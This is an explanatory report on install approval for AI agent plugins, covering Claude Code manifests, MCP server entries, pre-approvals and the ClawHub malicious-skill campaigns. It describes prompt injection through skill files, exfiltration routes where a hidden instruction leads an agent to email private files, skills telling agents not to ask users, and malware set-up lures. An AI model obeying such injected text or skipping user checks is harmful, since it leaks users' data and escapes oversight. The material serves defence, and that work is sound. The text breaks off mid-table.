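# Human approval before AI agent plugins are enabled: what install review can and cannot catch

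## What an install approval gate is and why it is used

An install approval gate is a technical rule that keeps a newly downloaded extension to an AI agent disabled until an authorised person approves it. An AI agent here means a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and call online services, and it picks its next step from the results. Many agent platforms let outside developers add to those tools, much as browsers accept extensions and phones accept apps. During install review, the authorised person reads what the extension claims to need and looks at what it contains.

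A platform can have an approval gate without any review, as when everyone clicks to approve without reading. An organization can also have a careful reviewer but no gate, so any colleague can enable a plugin without their approval.

### Components, and what installing one does

A component is anything a user installs to extend an agent. The simplest kind is a skill, which is a folder with an instruction file, usually SKILL.md, that the agent reads and follows, and often a few scripts. A hook is a command that runs at a set event, such as the start of a session, without the model choosing to run it. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from the AI company Anthropic and an open-source community. A plugin usually packages several of these components together.

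Part of what an MCP server provides appears only once it runs. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, describes how the agent's application opens a session with the server, negotiates capabilities with it, and discovers which tools, data and prompts it offers. The server may be a process on the user's own machine or a remote service that the application reaches over HTTP. If it is remote, there may be no server code on the user's disk to read.

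Each type of component can do harm in its own way. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026), a guide to the plugin system of Anthropic's coding agent, treats every type as an attack surface and ranks skill files first, because there is no automated defence against prompt injection through them. Prompt injection is text that an agent wrongly takes as an instruction, usually hidden in data such as a web page or an email. It is harder to guard against in a skill file, because the agent is designed to follow that file and a harmful sentence there looks much like the rest.

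To install a skill or a plugin, the installer copies files into a folder where the agent looks for them. For an MCP server, it adds an entry to a configuration file with a command to run or an address to connect to. Once the component is active, the agent reads the instruction file when a task seems to fit, hooks run when their events occur, and the server's tools appear in the list the model chooses from. The component works with whatever access the session already has, because installation does not by itself give it a separate account with narrower rights.

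The plugin invoice-match, invented here as an example, checks supplier invoices and emails the accounts team about discrepancies. Version 1.2.0 contains an instruction file, a Python script and an MCP server that starts from an unpinned package (one with no fixed version). Its manifest, the file that lists a component's contents and needs, declares that the plugin reads one invoices folder and sends email.

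Suppose an accountant enables invoice-match in an agent that runs under her own login. That login can also open the payroll folder, and the session holds a token for the company's file storage. The plugin's Python script runs as one of her processes, so unless the platform confines it, the script can open the payroll folder as well as the invoices. The manifest's line about one folder does not prevent this. Access that a session already holds, and that every component loaded into it can use, is called ambient authority.

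The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, also warns that a malicious plugin can inherit the assistant's access to files, web services and business applications. According to the PyPI description of *dshpkg*, an audit tool for plugins to the agent platform DeepSeek Harness, such plugins are arbitrary code that runs "with your session, your keys, and your files".

Platforms can limit this access. NVIDIA recommends running the whole development environment, including hooks, skills and the scripts that start MCP servers, in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Without a sandbox, a reviewer who approves invoice-match is giving it access to everything the accountant can reach, even if it declares few permissions.

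### Three neighbouring controls

Three other controls also stand between a component and the damage it could do. They act at different moments and settle different things.

| Control | When it acts | Who decides | What one decision covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace screening | Around publication | The marketplace's scanner or staff | One published version, for every user |
| Install approval gate | Before the component becomes active | The user, or someone with authority in the user's organisation | The whole component, in one setting |
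| Tool opt-in | Before the model can see a tool | The user | The visibility of that tool |
| Runtime approval | When the agent is about to act | Whoever receives the prompt | Usually one action |

Marketplace screening is the earliest check and uses the least information about the user. ClawHub, a public registry of agent skills, publishes the results of an automated scan beside each listing. In ClawHub's *Use DeepSeek TUI CLI as an autonomous code assistant* (2026), the scan found that the skill was open about its purpose but gave it a warning because one of its modes lets an outside program change the user's project and run shell commands without clear sandboxing. The advice was to install the skill only if the user trusts that program and is comfortable sharing code with DeepSeek, which no scanner can decide for the user.

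A clean scan result does not settle much either. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) gives a "benign" verdict, with medium confidence, to a skill that runs DeepSeek models on local machines, but advises verifying the third-party package behind it before installing. The scan found the skill's instructions consistent with its stated purpose. That finding cannot establish whether the skill belongs on a machine that also holds payroll data, because the answer depends on the machine.

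The other two controls act later, and OpenClaw's *Plugin permission requests*, from the documentation of an open-source agent platform, compares them. An optional tool is unavailable to the model until the user opts in, which OpenClaw classes as a gate at discovery time. This opt-in controls only which tools are exposed to the model, so it differs from an install gate, although both require the user to switch something on. A hook in the same plugin runs when its event occurs, whether or not the plugin's tools are exposed to the model.

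Runtime approval is a request for permission when the agent is about to take a particular action. In OpenClaw, a hook fires after the model picks a tool and before the tool runs. It pauses the call and sends a prompt with a title of at most 80 characters and a description of at most 512. The person can allow the action once, allow it always (if the plugin offers that) or deny it. If nobody responds within the time limit, which is two minutes by default and ten at most, OpenClaw blocks the call. It also blocks the call when no connected device or channel can show the prompt.

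A runtime prompt can contain facts that no install review could have. OpenClaw lets a plugin attach the number of recipients and up to five of their addresses to an email request, or the exact amount and payee to a payment. For example, a runtime prompt can show that a message from invoice-match is going to three people outside the company, when the install reviewer knew only that the plugin sends email.

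However, according to OpenClaw, the plugin code requesting approval supplies those facts, which are for display and never change the decision. Its developer also chooses whether the plugin requests approval at all. These requests therefore work well for an honest developer who wants a check on risky actions, or for a separate policy plugin that monitors other plugins' tools, but they are a poor defence against the plugin that writes them. OpenClaw keeps an independent approval for commands on the host machine, and tells developers that plugin requests do not replace it.

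The gates in OpenClaw's comparison control which tools the model can see and which actions may proceed. None of them is an install gate, so someone still has to decide whether the plugin's code should be installed.

### Why ask before enablement

Asking for approval early is useful because, in the ideal case, the component has not yet opened a file, sent a message or done anything else. The reviewer is looking at inert text and code, and any problem she finds has not yet harmed anyone.

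That ideal depends on the platform keeping download and activation separate, and not every installation procedure does. *Best plugins for DeepSeek Harness every developer should use in 2026*, from Composio, describes adding a sidebar to Harness by running one command, which fetches the latest version, and then refreshing the browser, with no pause to read anything. Harness plugins are also npm packages, and npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, has long let packages run scripts during installation. A reviewer who installs a package to inspect it may therefore already have run part of it. Some attacks bypass the gate altogether. The Isle of Man centre describes plugin pages that tell visitors to install a "helper" program first, which is itself the malware.

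Deciding at install also saves people many later decisions. According to DeepSeek's figures for November 2026, the average active Harness user uses about 60 million tokens (fragments of words) a day. Tokens are not actions, and a minority of heavy users may raise the average, but no one could reasonably approve every step of an agent working at that volume. People who get too many approval prompts also start approving them by reflex.

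One approval can cover months of use only if the component that runs in March is the one the reviewer read in January. Nobody can promise this for invoice-match, because its server starts from an unpinned package and a restart may bring in newer code. Even if the code stays the same, the agent may behave differently, which is a harder problem. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that established security frameworks assume components behave predictably according to fixed logic, whereas MCP puts a language model, whose behaviour depends on the text it reads, at the centre of security decisions. For example, an agent that uses the email tool to send discrepancy notices to the accounts team could, after reading a doctored invoice, use it to send something else to someone else. The reviewer's approval would cover that message too, although she had only considered the discrepancy notices.

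Refusing a component is also easier before it is enabled, because nobody's work depends on it yet. If a reviewer turns down invoice-match on its first day, somebody goes on checking invoices by hand. If an add-on looks malicious after it has been enabled, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends disabling it, replacing the tokens and credentials, going through the logs, and working out what it could reach.

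Even a refusal has a drawback, which grows with how much people want the component. For example, Composio recommends ModLens, a plugin that lets text-only DeepSeek models handle images, and a team that needs to read scanned documents would object strongly to a refusal. Refusal also works only if staff comply. If they can install the same component on their own laptops, they may stop telling a strict reviewer about it. The Coalition for Secure AI lists "shadow" servers, which are MCP servers that run without authorisation or monitoring, among the threats specific to the protocol.

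The last reason is accountability, since a named person has approved the plugin. This is useful when the organisation records the decision and the approver had the knowledge and authority to refuse. It adds very little when a user approves her own download on her own machine, because she would have borne the loss anyway. A recorded approval can even do harm if everyone else takes it to mean that somebody has read the code.

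There is a good case for requiring approval before a plugin is enabled, but it depends on conditions that a platform or employer has to create. Activation must actually pause for review, the plugin must stay the same after approval, a refusal must be hard to bypass, and the reviewer must have the power to refuse. Without these conditions, most of the reasons for requiring approval no longer apply, even though the approval button still works.

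### Who asks for a gate, and how firmly

Of the official and industry guidance, the Isle of Man centre's comes closest to explicitly asking for an approval gate. The centre tells organisations to keep an approved list and to limit which plugins and tools can be enabled and who can enable them. It also asks them to keep an inventory of enabled add-ons, with their versions and connections, and to log each time an add-on is enabled or granted permissions. Its reason is that organisations are at greater risk where review is weak or users can install add-ons without oversight.

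The Coalition for Secure AI supports install approval less directly. Its list of controls has headings for human-in-the-loop measures and lifecycle governance, and its concern about unauthorised servers implies that someone authorises the others. But the human approval it attributes to the MCP specification applies to tool invocations at runtime, so that passage does not clearly call for review at installation.

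Vendors give similar advice. Red Hat provides a five-minute audit of a plugin's repository for users to do before they run the install command. DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* recommends installing only plugins, MCP servers, skills, hooks and dependencies that "come from trusted sources and have been reviewed". It also recommends human approval for any operation that could cause significant changes, so DeepSeek advises both install review and runtime approval.

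All of this is advice. The Isle of Man centre recommends its measures but sets no penalty for ignoring them. The coalition's governing board approved its paper on 8 January 2026, but the text is still marked "draft" and excludes legal and regulatory requirements from its scope. DeepSeek's policy puts its sentence about reviewed plugins under "Security Recommendations" and uses "must not" only in its second half, for forbidden uses such as military work and cyberattacks. The MCP specification has consent provisions, but they concern people who build software on the protocol. Install review becomes compulsory for an ordinary user or employee when an employer requires it or a platform blocks unapproved components.

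### The scale of the job

DeepSeek Harness shows how quickly the amount of material to review can grow. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, released version 0.1 on 13 August 2026. DeepSeek describes every capability of the agent as a plugin that a developer can swap, including models, tools, storage, the user interface and sandboxes. A reviewer may therefore have to decide whether to approve a new sandbox, which is supposed to contain the other parts of the system.

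According to ITHome's *DeepSeek Harness*, a Chinese news report on DeepSeek's 5 November announcement, outside developers had by then produced about 35,000 plugins, and about 60 per cent of active users had built or installed at least one. The platform had 1.54 million daily active users on 4 November, counting those who use DeepSeek's own servers. At the end of September it had about 271,000, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek’s AI agent platform hits 1.54 million daily users*.

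These numbers come from DeepSeek, and Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*, an entry on a site that tracks coding agents, notes that nobody has independently audited them. The Business Times reports that 60 per cent of users had "built" a plugin, but DeepSeek said they had built or installed one. Users who built their own plugins already knew what was in them, so the combined figure does not show how many had to decide whether to install a stranger's. The count of 35,000 plugins also does not show how many are substantial, and DeepSeek says their sophistication varies.

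The growth is easier to believe than the exact total. About three weeks after launch, dshpkg's author counted more than 13,000 code repositories with the Harness plugin tag. Repository tags are a looser measure than whatever DeepSeek used, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but either is far more than a small team could read carefully. The same author complained that nobody was checking what the plugins did. That complaint may be fair, although the author was promoting a tool for checking them.

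DeepSeek has said it will improve plugin security and build an official marketplace, but the marketplace was still a plan in early November. In its policy, the company tells people to install plugins that "have been reviewed" but does not name a reviewer. That leaves someone adding a plugin at home to review it themselves.

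## Reading the manifest

Someone reviewing a component alone, as most home users do, will usually open the manifest first because it is short and describes what the component is for. How much they can conclude from it depends on what the platform does with each line. Some lines restrict the component, and the platform blocks anything outside those limits. Others give it permissions, such as running a command without prompting the user. Many only describe the component, which can do the same things whether those lines are true or false.

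On Android and in Chrome, the manifest limits what an app or extension can access. An Android developer lists in the manifest the protected data and functions the app wants, and the user must also approve sensitive ones, such as contacts or location. If the developer leaves contacts out, Android refuses the app's attempts to read them. Chrome likewise withholds its browsing-history functions from an extension whose manifest does not request them. An app can still misuse the access it has, but a reviewer can trust that it lacks any protected access missing from its manifest. In the agent formats below, a missing permission is usually not evidence that the plugin lacks that access.

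### The header of a skill

A skill's header is a block of short fields at the top of SKILL.md, between two lines of dashes. Agent Skills, the open standard that several agent platforms follow, requires two fields, name and description, and defines four optional ones: licence, compatibility, metadata and allowed-tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepts all six and more than a dozen others, and requires none of them. The table lists the fields that matter most to a reviewer and their effects in Claude Code, as Anthropic documented them in November 2026.

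| Field | Effect | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | Informs | What the user types to start the skill |
| `description` | Informs | The stated purpose, which the model also reads to decide when to load the skill |
| `compatibility` | Informs | Stated requirements, such as internet access |
| `metadata` | Informs | Whatever the developer chose to record |
| `paths` | Restricts automatic loading only | Which files prompt the agent to load the skill |
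| `disable-model-invocation` | Restricts | Whether the agent can start the skill on its own |
| `disallowed-tools` | Restricts | Which tools the agent loses until the user's next message |
| `allowed-tools` | Grants | Which tools run without a prompt until the user's next message |
| `hooks` | Grants | Which commands run at set events, from the skill's first use to the end of the session |

None of these fields limits which folders a skill can read, which websites it can contact or whom it can email. The `paths` field only controls when Claude Code loads the skill automatically, though a reviewer could mistake a header line such as `paths: invoices/**` for a limit on the files the skill can open. Once the skill is loaded, its instructions can send the agent to any file the session can read.

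The `compatibility` field is useful when the developer is honest. One of the standard's examples is a skill that requires git, docker, jq and internet access, and a reviewer who reads that knows to ask what the skill sends out. If the field is absent, the reviewer learns nothing about network use, because Claude Code accepts the field but doesn't act on it.

A restricting field can also fail without anyone noticing. Claude Code ignores field names it does not recognise and reports no error, so `disallowed_tools`, with an underscore instead of a hyphen, removes no tools. If a typo makes the header unreadable, the skill still loads, with no fields set. A reviewer relying on a restriction should therefore check its spelling.

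The restriction on tools is also missing from the open standard, and claude.ai rejects an uploaded skill with it in the header. A developer who wants one skill to work on several platforms therefore has a standard field for removing prompts but none for removing tools. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the standard "quite heavily under-specified", citing the metadata and allowed-tools fields as examples. The standard marks `allowed-tools` as experimental and includes a warning that support may vary between platforms.

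### What allowed-tools does

In Claude Code, the `allowed-tools` entry in a skill's manifest is a pre-approval, which means it lets the listed tools run without asking the user. According to Anthropic, the skill can still call every other tool, subject to the user's own permission settings. The entry's name suggests that a skill may use only the listed tools, and Claude Ninja's *Allowed Tools*, an undated tutorial, makes this mistake when it describes the list as a "safety boundary" that confines the skill to authorised actions.

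The `allowed-tools` field works in nearly the opposite way to an Android permission. Deleting a permission from an Android manifest removes an ability from the app, whereas deleting an entry from `allowed-tools` leaves the agent with the tool and restores the user's approval prompt. A reviewer who thinks the field restricts the agent will be reassured to see it filled in, even though a skill without it would prompt her for approval more often.

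Pre-approvals also vary widely in scope. One sample skill in Anthropic's documentation, which draws charts, pre-approves a single script in its own folder. Another, in the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, draws a map of a project's files and pre-approves `Bash(python3 *)`. Bash is the tool that runs shell commands, and the asterisk stands for anything, so this line covers every command that starts with `python3`, although the skill needs only one script. A reviewer who finds the same line in a stranger's skill can ask the developer to narrow it to the script the skill needs.

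The pre-approval lasts for one turn, meaning everything the agent does between one user message and the next. A turn may take a few seconds for a quick question, but an agent working through a month of invoices on a single instruction could spend hours in one turn, with the prompts off throughout.

Anthropic's description of the field has changed twice in five months. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* described the pre-approval as lasting while the skill was active. The August version limited it to one turn and added that, for skills stored in a project, it took effect only after the user accepted a dialog about trusting that folder. In November, Anthropic kept the one-turn limit but wrote that Claude Code applies the pre-approval even in a non-interactive run in a folder the user has never trusted. Some of these changes may correct the documentation rather than reflect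 changes in the software, but a reviewer who still follows the August version would be relying on a safeguard that Anthropic now says does not exist.

### How a pre-approval travels

A user can also switch off prompts by choosing not to be asked again when one appears. Anthropic says that the saved rule applies to later sessions in the same repository (a project folder under version control), and that Claude Code offers this choice only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

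A pre-approval in a skill's header has neither limit, because it is part of the file and is copied with it. If a developer commits a skill to a shared repository, a colleague who copies the repository and uses the skill there loses the same prompts, even if she has never read the header. Anthropic warns that a skill can grant itself broad tool access this way, and tells users to review the `allowed-tools` lines in a repository before running Claude Code in it. An organisation can also disable these grants centrally, with a setting that makes Claude Code apply only the organisation's own permission rules.

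When a skill is part of a plugin, the person installing it also chooses one of Anthropic's three scopes, which determine where the plugin is enabled. User scope enables it in every project on the machine. If the accountant installs invoice-match at user scope for her invoices, its pre-approval also applies when the agent invokes the skill in her payroll project. Project scope records the plugin as enabled in a settings file shared by everyone working in the repository, although each colleague still has to run the install command once for each copy of the repository. Local scope limits the plugin to one user in one repository, which makes it the sensible choice for a plugin she has only just reviewed.

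### The plugin manifest and the folders beside it

The manifest of a Claude Code plugin is an optional file named `plugin.json`. The only field that Anthropic's *Plugins reference* (October 2026 edition) requires in it is a name. If the file is missing, Claude Code loads whatever components it finds in the standard folders. A reviewer therefore has to read the folder listing as part of the manifest.

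The name, version, description and author are the developer's own claims. Anthropic's validation command flags a plugin name that passes as one of Anthropic's own, but Claude Code still installs and loads the plugin. The marketplace name, which comes after the @ sign in the install command, is better evidence of where a plugin comes from. According to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, Claude Code blocks outsiders from using the official marketplace names, and checks again each time it loads a marketplace.

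The reference describes no field for declaring access to files, websites or email. A developer can put such a declaration under `metadata`, a free-form field that Claude Code does not read. If the developer adds a top-level `permissions` field instead, Claude Code strips it and loads the plugin anyway. The validation command is worth running because it would warn about the stripped field, but a pass means only that the manifest will load.

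Some other fields affect what the user is agreeing to:

- `dependencies` names other plugins that this one needs. Claude Code installs and enables them at the same time, so one approval may cover several plugins.
- `userConfig` lists values that Claude Code asks the user to supply, such as an access token. A reviewer can see from it which secrets the plugin wants. Claude Code passes every one of these values to the plugin's hooks, including a token that the developer meant for a single server.
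- `defaultEnabled` controls whether the plugin starts switched on, which it does unless the developer or the marketplace chooses otherwise. Setting it to false leaves time for review between installation and use, but a plugin that another enabled plugin depends on starts enabled regardless.

The rest comes from the folders. The September 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Plugins reference* gives a standard place for each kind of component.

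| Location in the plugin | What it holds | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| `skills/` or `commands/` | Instruction files, sometimes with scripts | When the user or the agent invokes them |
| `agents/` | Instructions for subagents, which the main agent can delegate work to | When the agent delegates a task |
| `hooks/hooks.json` | Commands, web requests or other actions tied to events | Each time the event occurs |
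| `.mcp.json` | Start-up entries for MCP servers | As soon as the user enables the plugin |
| `monitors/monitors.json` | Background shell commands | Throughout an interactive session, outside any sandbox |

Claude Code does not let a subagent that comes with a plugin define its own hooks or MCP servers, or set its own permission mode. The plugin itself can still contain hooks and servers, so the restriction affects where a reviewer has to look more than what the plugin can do.

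The manifest can list components too, and the way Claude Code combines the two sources is easy to get wrong because it varies by component type. If the manifest lists commands or agents, Claude Code uses that list and ignores the standard folder. If it lists skills, Claude Code loads them in addition to those in the folder. Hooks and MCP servers merge, so a plugin with one harmless hook in its manifest may have ten more in `hooks/hooks.json`. If two servers share a name, the manifest's entry replaces the one in `.mcp.json`, so a reviewer who read only `.mcp.json` would have checked a server that never starts.

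A marketplace's entry for a plugin can also add skills, commands and agents, which Claude Code by default appends to those listed in the manifest. If both define hooks for the same event, the marketplace's hooks replace the manifest's. A reviewer who reads every file in the plugin's repository can therefore miss a component unless she also reads the marketplace's catalogue file.

### The start-up entry of an MCP server

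An entry for a local MCP server is a few lines long. The `command` field names the program to run, `args` lists its arguments, and `env` sets environment variables, which are named values that a program reads when it starts. An entry for a remote server has a web address instead of a command, and sometimes headers that carry a credential.

The entry has no permission field, so without a sandbox the server starts with all the permissions the session already has. The server can also read variables that `env` doesn't list. Red Hat warns that an installed plugin gets full access to the user's environment variables.

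The arguments are the most informative part. In one example in Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, the command is `npx`, a tool that fetches and runs packages from npm, and the arguments are a package name and an option. A reviewer can tell that the server's code comes from npm, not from the plugin's own files, and that the package isn't pinned to a version. She cannot tell what the code does or which tools the server will offer.

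Anthropic advises users to verify that they trust each server before connecting it. The start-up entry gives them a package name or web address to start from, but they have to check it elsewhere. The validation command helps a little by warning about unencrypted addresses on other machines and headers that appear to contain a credential in plain text.

Runtime approval does not cover what a review of the manifest misses, because the server starts running as soon as the user enables the plugin and can act before the model calls any of its tools.

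### What the installer has to show

A reviewer working from a dialog can judge only what it displays. The clearest rule on this is SEP-1024, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), a proposal with final status in the MCP specification process. It covers applications that let a user set up a local MCP server with one click. Some of these applications ran the server's start-up command as soon as the user clicked, without displaying it.

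Under SEP-1024, the application must show the exact command in full, with all its arguments and parameters, and clearly warn that the operation may be dangerous. The user must actively approve the installation, for example by pressing a button or ticking a box, and must be able to cancel. If the user refuses or does not respond, the installation must not go ahead.

The ban on shortening commands matters most because the end of a long command can change what the beginning does. A reviewer who sees only the first part may approve something quite different from what runs. The proposal does not mention environment variables, which can also change a program's behaviour, and it leaves out remote servers, skills and hooks. Delimarsky accepts that users may approve malicious commands despite the warning, that attackers may write commands that look legitimate, and that applications may implement the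 dialog badly.

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, added an installation dialog for MCP servers in July 2025. In the den.dev post *Visual Studio Code And The MCP Installation Prompt*, Delimarsky praises the dialog for showing the command before anything runs, but points out that it does nothing to stop a user who clicks Install. According to Oasis Security's *Envade*, the dialog in versions before 1.119.1 showed five fields of a server's configuration and saved five more that the user never saw. Microsoft lists those versions as affected. A reviewer should check the editor's version before relying on the dialog.

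For invoice-match, a dialog that fully met SEP-1024 would show only `npx` and the name of a package. The reviewer could use the name to look up the package, but she would have to find the code herself.

Inside a Claude Code session, the install command opens a details pane for the whole plugin, and nothing installs until the user picks a scope. The pane shows the plugin's description and, according to Anthropic, can list the commands, agents, skills, hooks and servers the plugin will add. For plugins in Anthropic's official marketplace, it also shows the date of the last update and sometimes an estimate of the plugin's token use.

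For a plugin from a local or custom marketplace, the pane may be unable to list the components and show only the line "Components will be discovered at installation". This may not matter much in a company's own catalogue, where colleagues wrote the plugins, but a user installing from a stranger's catalogue would be approving a plugin without knowing whether it contains a hook. To find out before installing, she can read the files at the source named in the marketplace entry.

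Even a full list leaves out a good deal. Anthropic's description of the pane does not mention the text of hook commands, the arguments of servers, the `allowed-tools` lines or the dependencies, though Claude Code names the dependencies in a message after installing them. SEP-1024 was written for links and buttons that set up a single server, and it is unclear whether installing a plugin that contains one counts. If a plugin dialog followed the same principle, it would display the full command of every server, hook and monitor, along with the pre-approvals and the dependencies. When a marketplace installs a plugin by running a command, Claude Code already shows the user that command and asks her to accept it.

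Some routes bypass the pane. A user can install a plugin from the system's command line, and if she names a new marketplace in the same command, Claude Code adds that marketplace without asking her to confirm. Plugins that she or her organisation has turned on for her claude.ai account download in the background when she starts a session.

### The manifest of invoice-match 1.2.0

Suppose the developer of invoice-match has written it as a Claude Code plugin, with this `plugin.json`:

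```json
{
  "name": "invoice-match",
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "description": "Checks supplier invoices and emails discrepancies to accounts",
  "author": { "name": "Example Ledger Tools" },
  "metadata": { "access": ["read ./invoices", "send email"] },
  "mcpServers": {
    "mail": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["@example/invoice-mail"],
      "env": { "MAIL_TO": "accounts@example.com" }
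    }
  }
}
```

The plugin's SKILL.md begins with this header:

```yaml
---
name: invoice-match
description: Check supplier invoices and report discrepancies
paths: invoices/**
allowed-tools: Bash(python3 *)
---
```

| Line | Effect | What the reviewer can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| `name` (both files) | Informs | What to search for. Anyone could publish a plugin under this name. |
| `version` | Informs | Which release of the plugin this is. The number does not cover the mail package. |
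| `description` (both files) | Informs | The stated purpose, against which she can judge everything else |
| `author` | Informs | A name to look up, which the developer typed in herself |
| `metadata` | Informs | The declared permissions, which Claude Code does not read |
| `mcpServers`, `mail` | Grants | A program called "mail" starts when the user enables the plugin |
| `command`, `args` | Grants | The program's code comes from npm, in no fixed version |
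| `env` | Informs | An address handed to the server, which may also write to others |
| `paths` | Restricts automatic loading only | The skill loads by itself when the agent works on invoices. It can still open other files. |
| `allowed-tools` | Grants | Python commands run without a prompt during the turn, including ones unrelated to the plugin's script |

The declared permissions are the two entries under `metadata`, but nothing in either file enforces them. The lines that do have an effect start a program and remove prompts. The only restriction is on when the skill loads. The email address looks like it limits who can receive messages, but it doesn't.

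An honest developer could have written this manifest, and so could a dishonest one. Before approving it, the reviewer would still need answers to these questions:

1. Which release of `@example/invoice-mail` will run, and who publishes it?
2. Which tools does the mail server offer besides sending a message?
3. Can it write to addresses other than the accounts team's, and does it attach the invoices?
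4. Whose email account does it use? The manifest asks for no password or token, so the server must get its access some other way.
5. Does the Python script open anything outside the invoices folder, or contact the internet?
6. Why does the skill need approval for every Python command when it has one script?
7. Do the plugin's folders or the marketplace entry contain hooks, monitors or further skills that the manifest does not list?

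## What a reviewer can catch from declared permissions

Most of those questions require reading the code, but a reviewer can decide a good deal beforehand from the manifest, the instruction file and the marketplace listing. In the malicious skills that researchers have documented so far, the declared permissions rarely revealed the attack, while the set-up instructions revealed it much more often.

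### The signs on the page

A reviewer can catch requests for access that the stated purpose does not explain, such as a calendar plugin requesting a payment token. Most people look for this first, but it catches fewer attackers than one might expect. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 632 faults in 157 skills whose malicious behaviour they had confirmed by running them in isolation. Only four of the faults were requests for more permission than the skill needed. An attacker has little reason to request more, since a skill usually runs with all of the user's access. The check is more useful for catching honest developers who ask for too much.

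An unexpected name or publisher is also worth checking. Koi (2026), a security company that audited every skill on ClawHub, found 29 whose names imitated ClawHub's own command-line tool, some by doubling a single letter. A reviewer can catch these by comparing the name with the official one.

Publishers are harder to judge. ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that nobody could have distinguished the accounts behind the largest campaign from legitimate newcomers in advance. Popularity doesn't help much either. Meller (2026) reports in *From magic to malware* that the most downloaded skill on ClawHub when he looked, a Twitter tool, delivered malware.

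A reviewer can see in an MCP server's entry whether the start-up command fetches outside code and whether the version number is missing. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond the Protocol* that `npx` and its Python counterpart `uvx` download the server again each time it starts, so the publisher can change it after the review. Many legitimate servers start this way, and the sensible response is to ask for a fixed version. A skill that takes its instructions or code from a web address while it runs is a worse sign. Snyk (2026), a software-security company, found this in 21 per cent of the malicious skills it confirmed, against 2.9 per cent of all skills on ClawHub.

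Broad pre-approvals are easy to see in the header, but the body of SKILL.md can also loosen control, for example with an instruction to proceed without asking. Such an instruction can't turn off the platform's own prompts, but it can stop the agent from checking with the user where no prompt applies. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) found that these instructions are concentrated in skills that can run code, and that scanners miss most of them because they aren't set up to look for them.

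The best sign of a malicious skill is a set-up step that asks the user or the agent to run something from elsewhere. Snyk's detector for suspicious downloads flagged every malicious skill the company confirmed, 10.9 per cent of skills on ClawHub, and none of the 100 most used skills at another registry, Skills.sh. The first result overstates the detector's reliability because, as *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) explains, Snyk's researchers confirmed malicious skills from among those their scanner had already flagged. The result for popular skills is more informative, and suggests that a reviewer who stops at every such step would seldom delay a well-known skill.

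Legitimate skills also have prerequisites, such as git from its official site. A prerequisite is a reason to stop if it involves a program the reviewer has never heard of, a download from an unrelated account, a password-protected archive, or a command she can't read.

### Combinations of access

A permission that is harmless by itself can complete a route for data to leave. The route needs private data, text from outsiders, and a channel for sending things out. Suppose an agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction. The instruction tells it to open a private file and email the contents to a stranger. If the agent has no access to private files, there is nothing to steal, and if it cannot send anything out, the file stays where it is. Without the web page, the stranger has no way to give the instruction. (A malicious developer doesn't need the web page, because he can write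 the instruction into the skill himself.)

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) sorts the tools of 1,360 MCP servers by capability. It classes a file reader as a "privacy access tool", for example, and a search tool as an "external ingestion tool". A reviewer can sort a plugin's tools the same way, but she has to include the tools already available in the session. If one plugin reads the customer database and another posts to a chat service, each may be fine alone, but together they could leak customer data. Song and colleagues describe a malicious server whose tool descriptions steer the agent into misusing the tools of a different, trusted server.

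The evidence that combinations reveal intent is weaker than the argument that they create risk. Liu and colleagues found that 58 of their 157 malicious skills both harvested credentials and sent data to an outside address. The odds of sending data outside were 2.24 times as high for skills that harvested credentials as for those that did not. They report a p-value of 0.020 and say the result remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with 91 possible pairs of patterns, the usual correction would require a value below about 0.0006. Because all 157 skills were malicious, the result also cannot show how many benign skills have the same pair.

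Honest skills often send private data out. An email summariser, for example, has to read email and deliver the summary somewhere. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner with ClawHub's own verdicts on 67,453 skills. By their counts, SkillSpector warned of data exfiltration in 2.9 per cent of the skills that ClawHub rated clean and 3.9 per cent of those it rated suspicious, a small difference. Warnings about dangerous code execution separated the two groups much better, appearing for 0.7 per cent of clean skills and 5.2 per cent of suspicious ones.

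So a complete route is a reason to remove one part of it, and only sometimes a reason to refuse the plugin. The outbound channel is often the easiest part to remove, for instance by restricting an email tool to a fixed list of recipients.

### The ClawHub campaigns

The first malicious skill in the campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc appeared on 27 January 2026, according to *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese security company. Four days later, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills in one day. Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February, after finding 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, 335 of them from ClawHavoc.

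Nearly all of the 335 worked the same way. The documentation looked professional and described a plausible tool, but its "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program for the user to install first, and that program was malware. Antiy CERT notes that the documentation could run to 500 or 700 lines. A reviewer who skimmed it could easily miss the few lines about the helper program.

VirusTotal, which checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, describes one publisher, hightower6eu, in *From Automation to Infection* (2026). It had by then tied 314 malicious skills to that account. No engine flagged its example, a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that contained almost no code, but the skill's SKILL.md file openly included instructions to download and run a program from an outside account.

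ClawHub started screening skills with VirusTotal and its own ClawScan because of findings that Koi and other security companies published in February. In June, Unit 42, the threat-research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported five malicious skills that it had still found available between February and May. The table lists them alongside VirusTotal's example.

| Skill | What a reader could have noticed | What the labels said | What took deeper inspection |
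|---|---|---|---|
| "Yahoo Finance" (hightower6eu) | A required program from an unrelated account, and a publisher with hundreds of other skills | No antivirus detection; ClawHub had no VirusTotal screening yet | That the program was a trojan, which on a Mac stole passwords and browser data |
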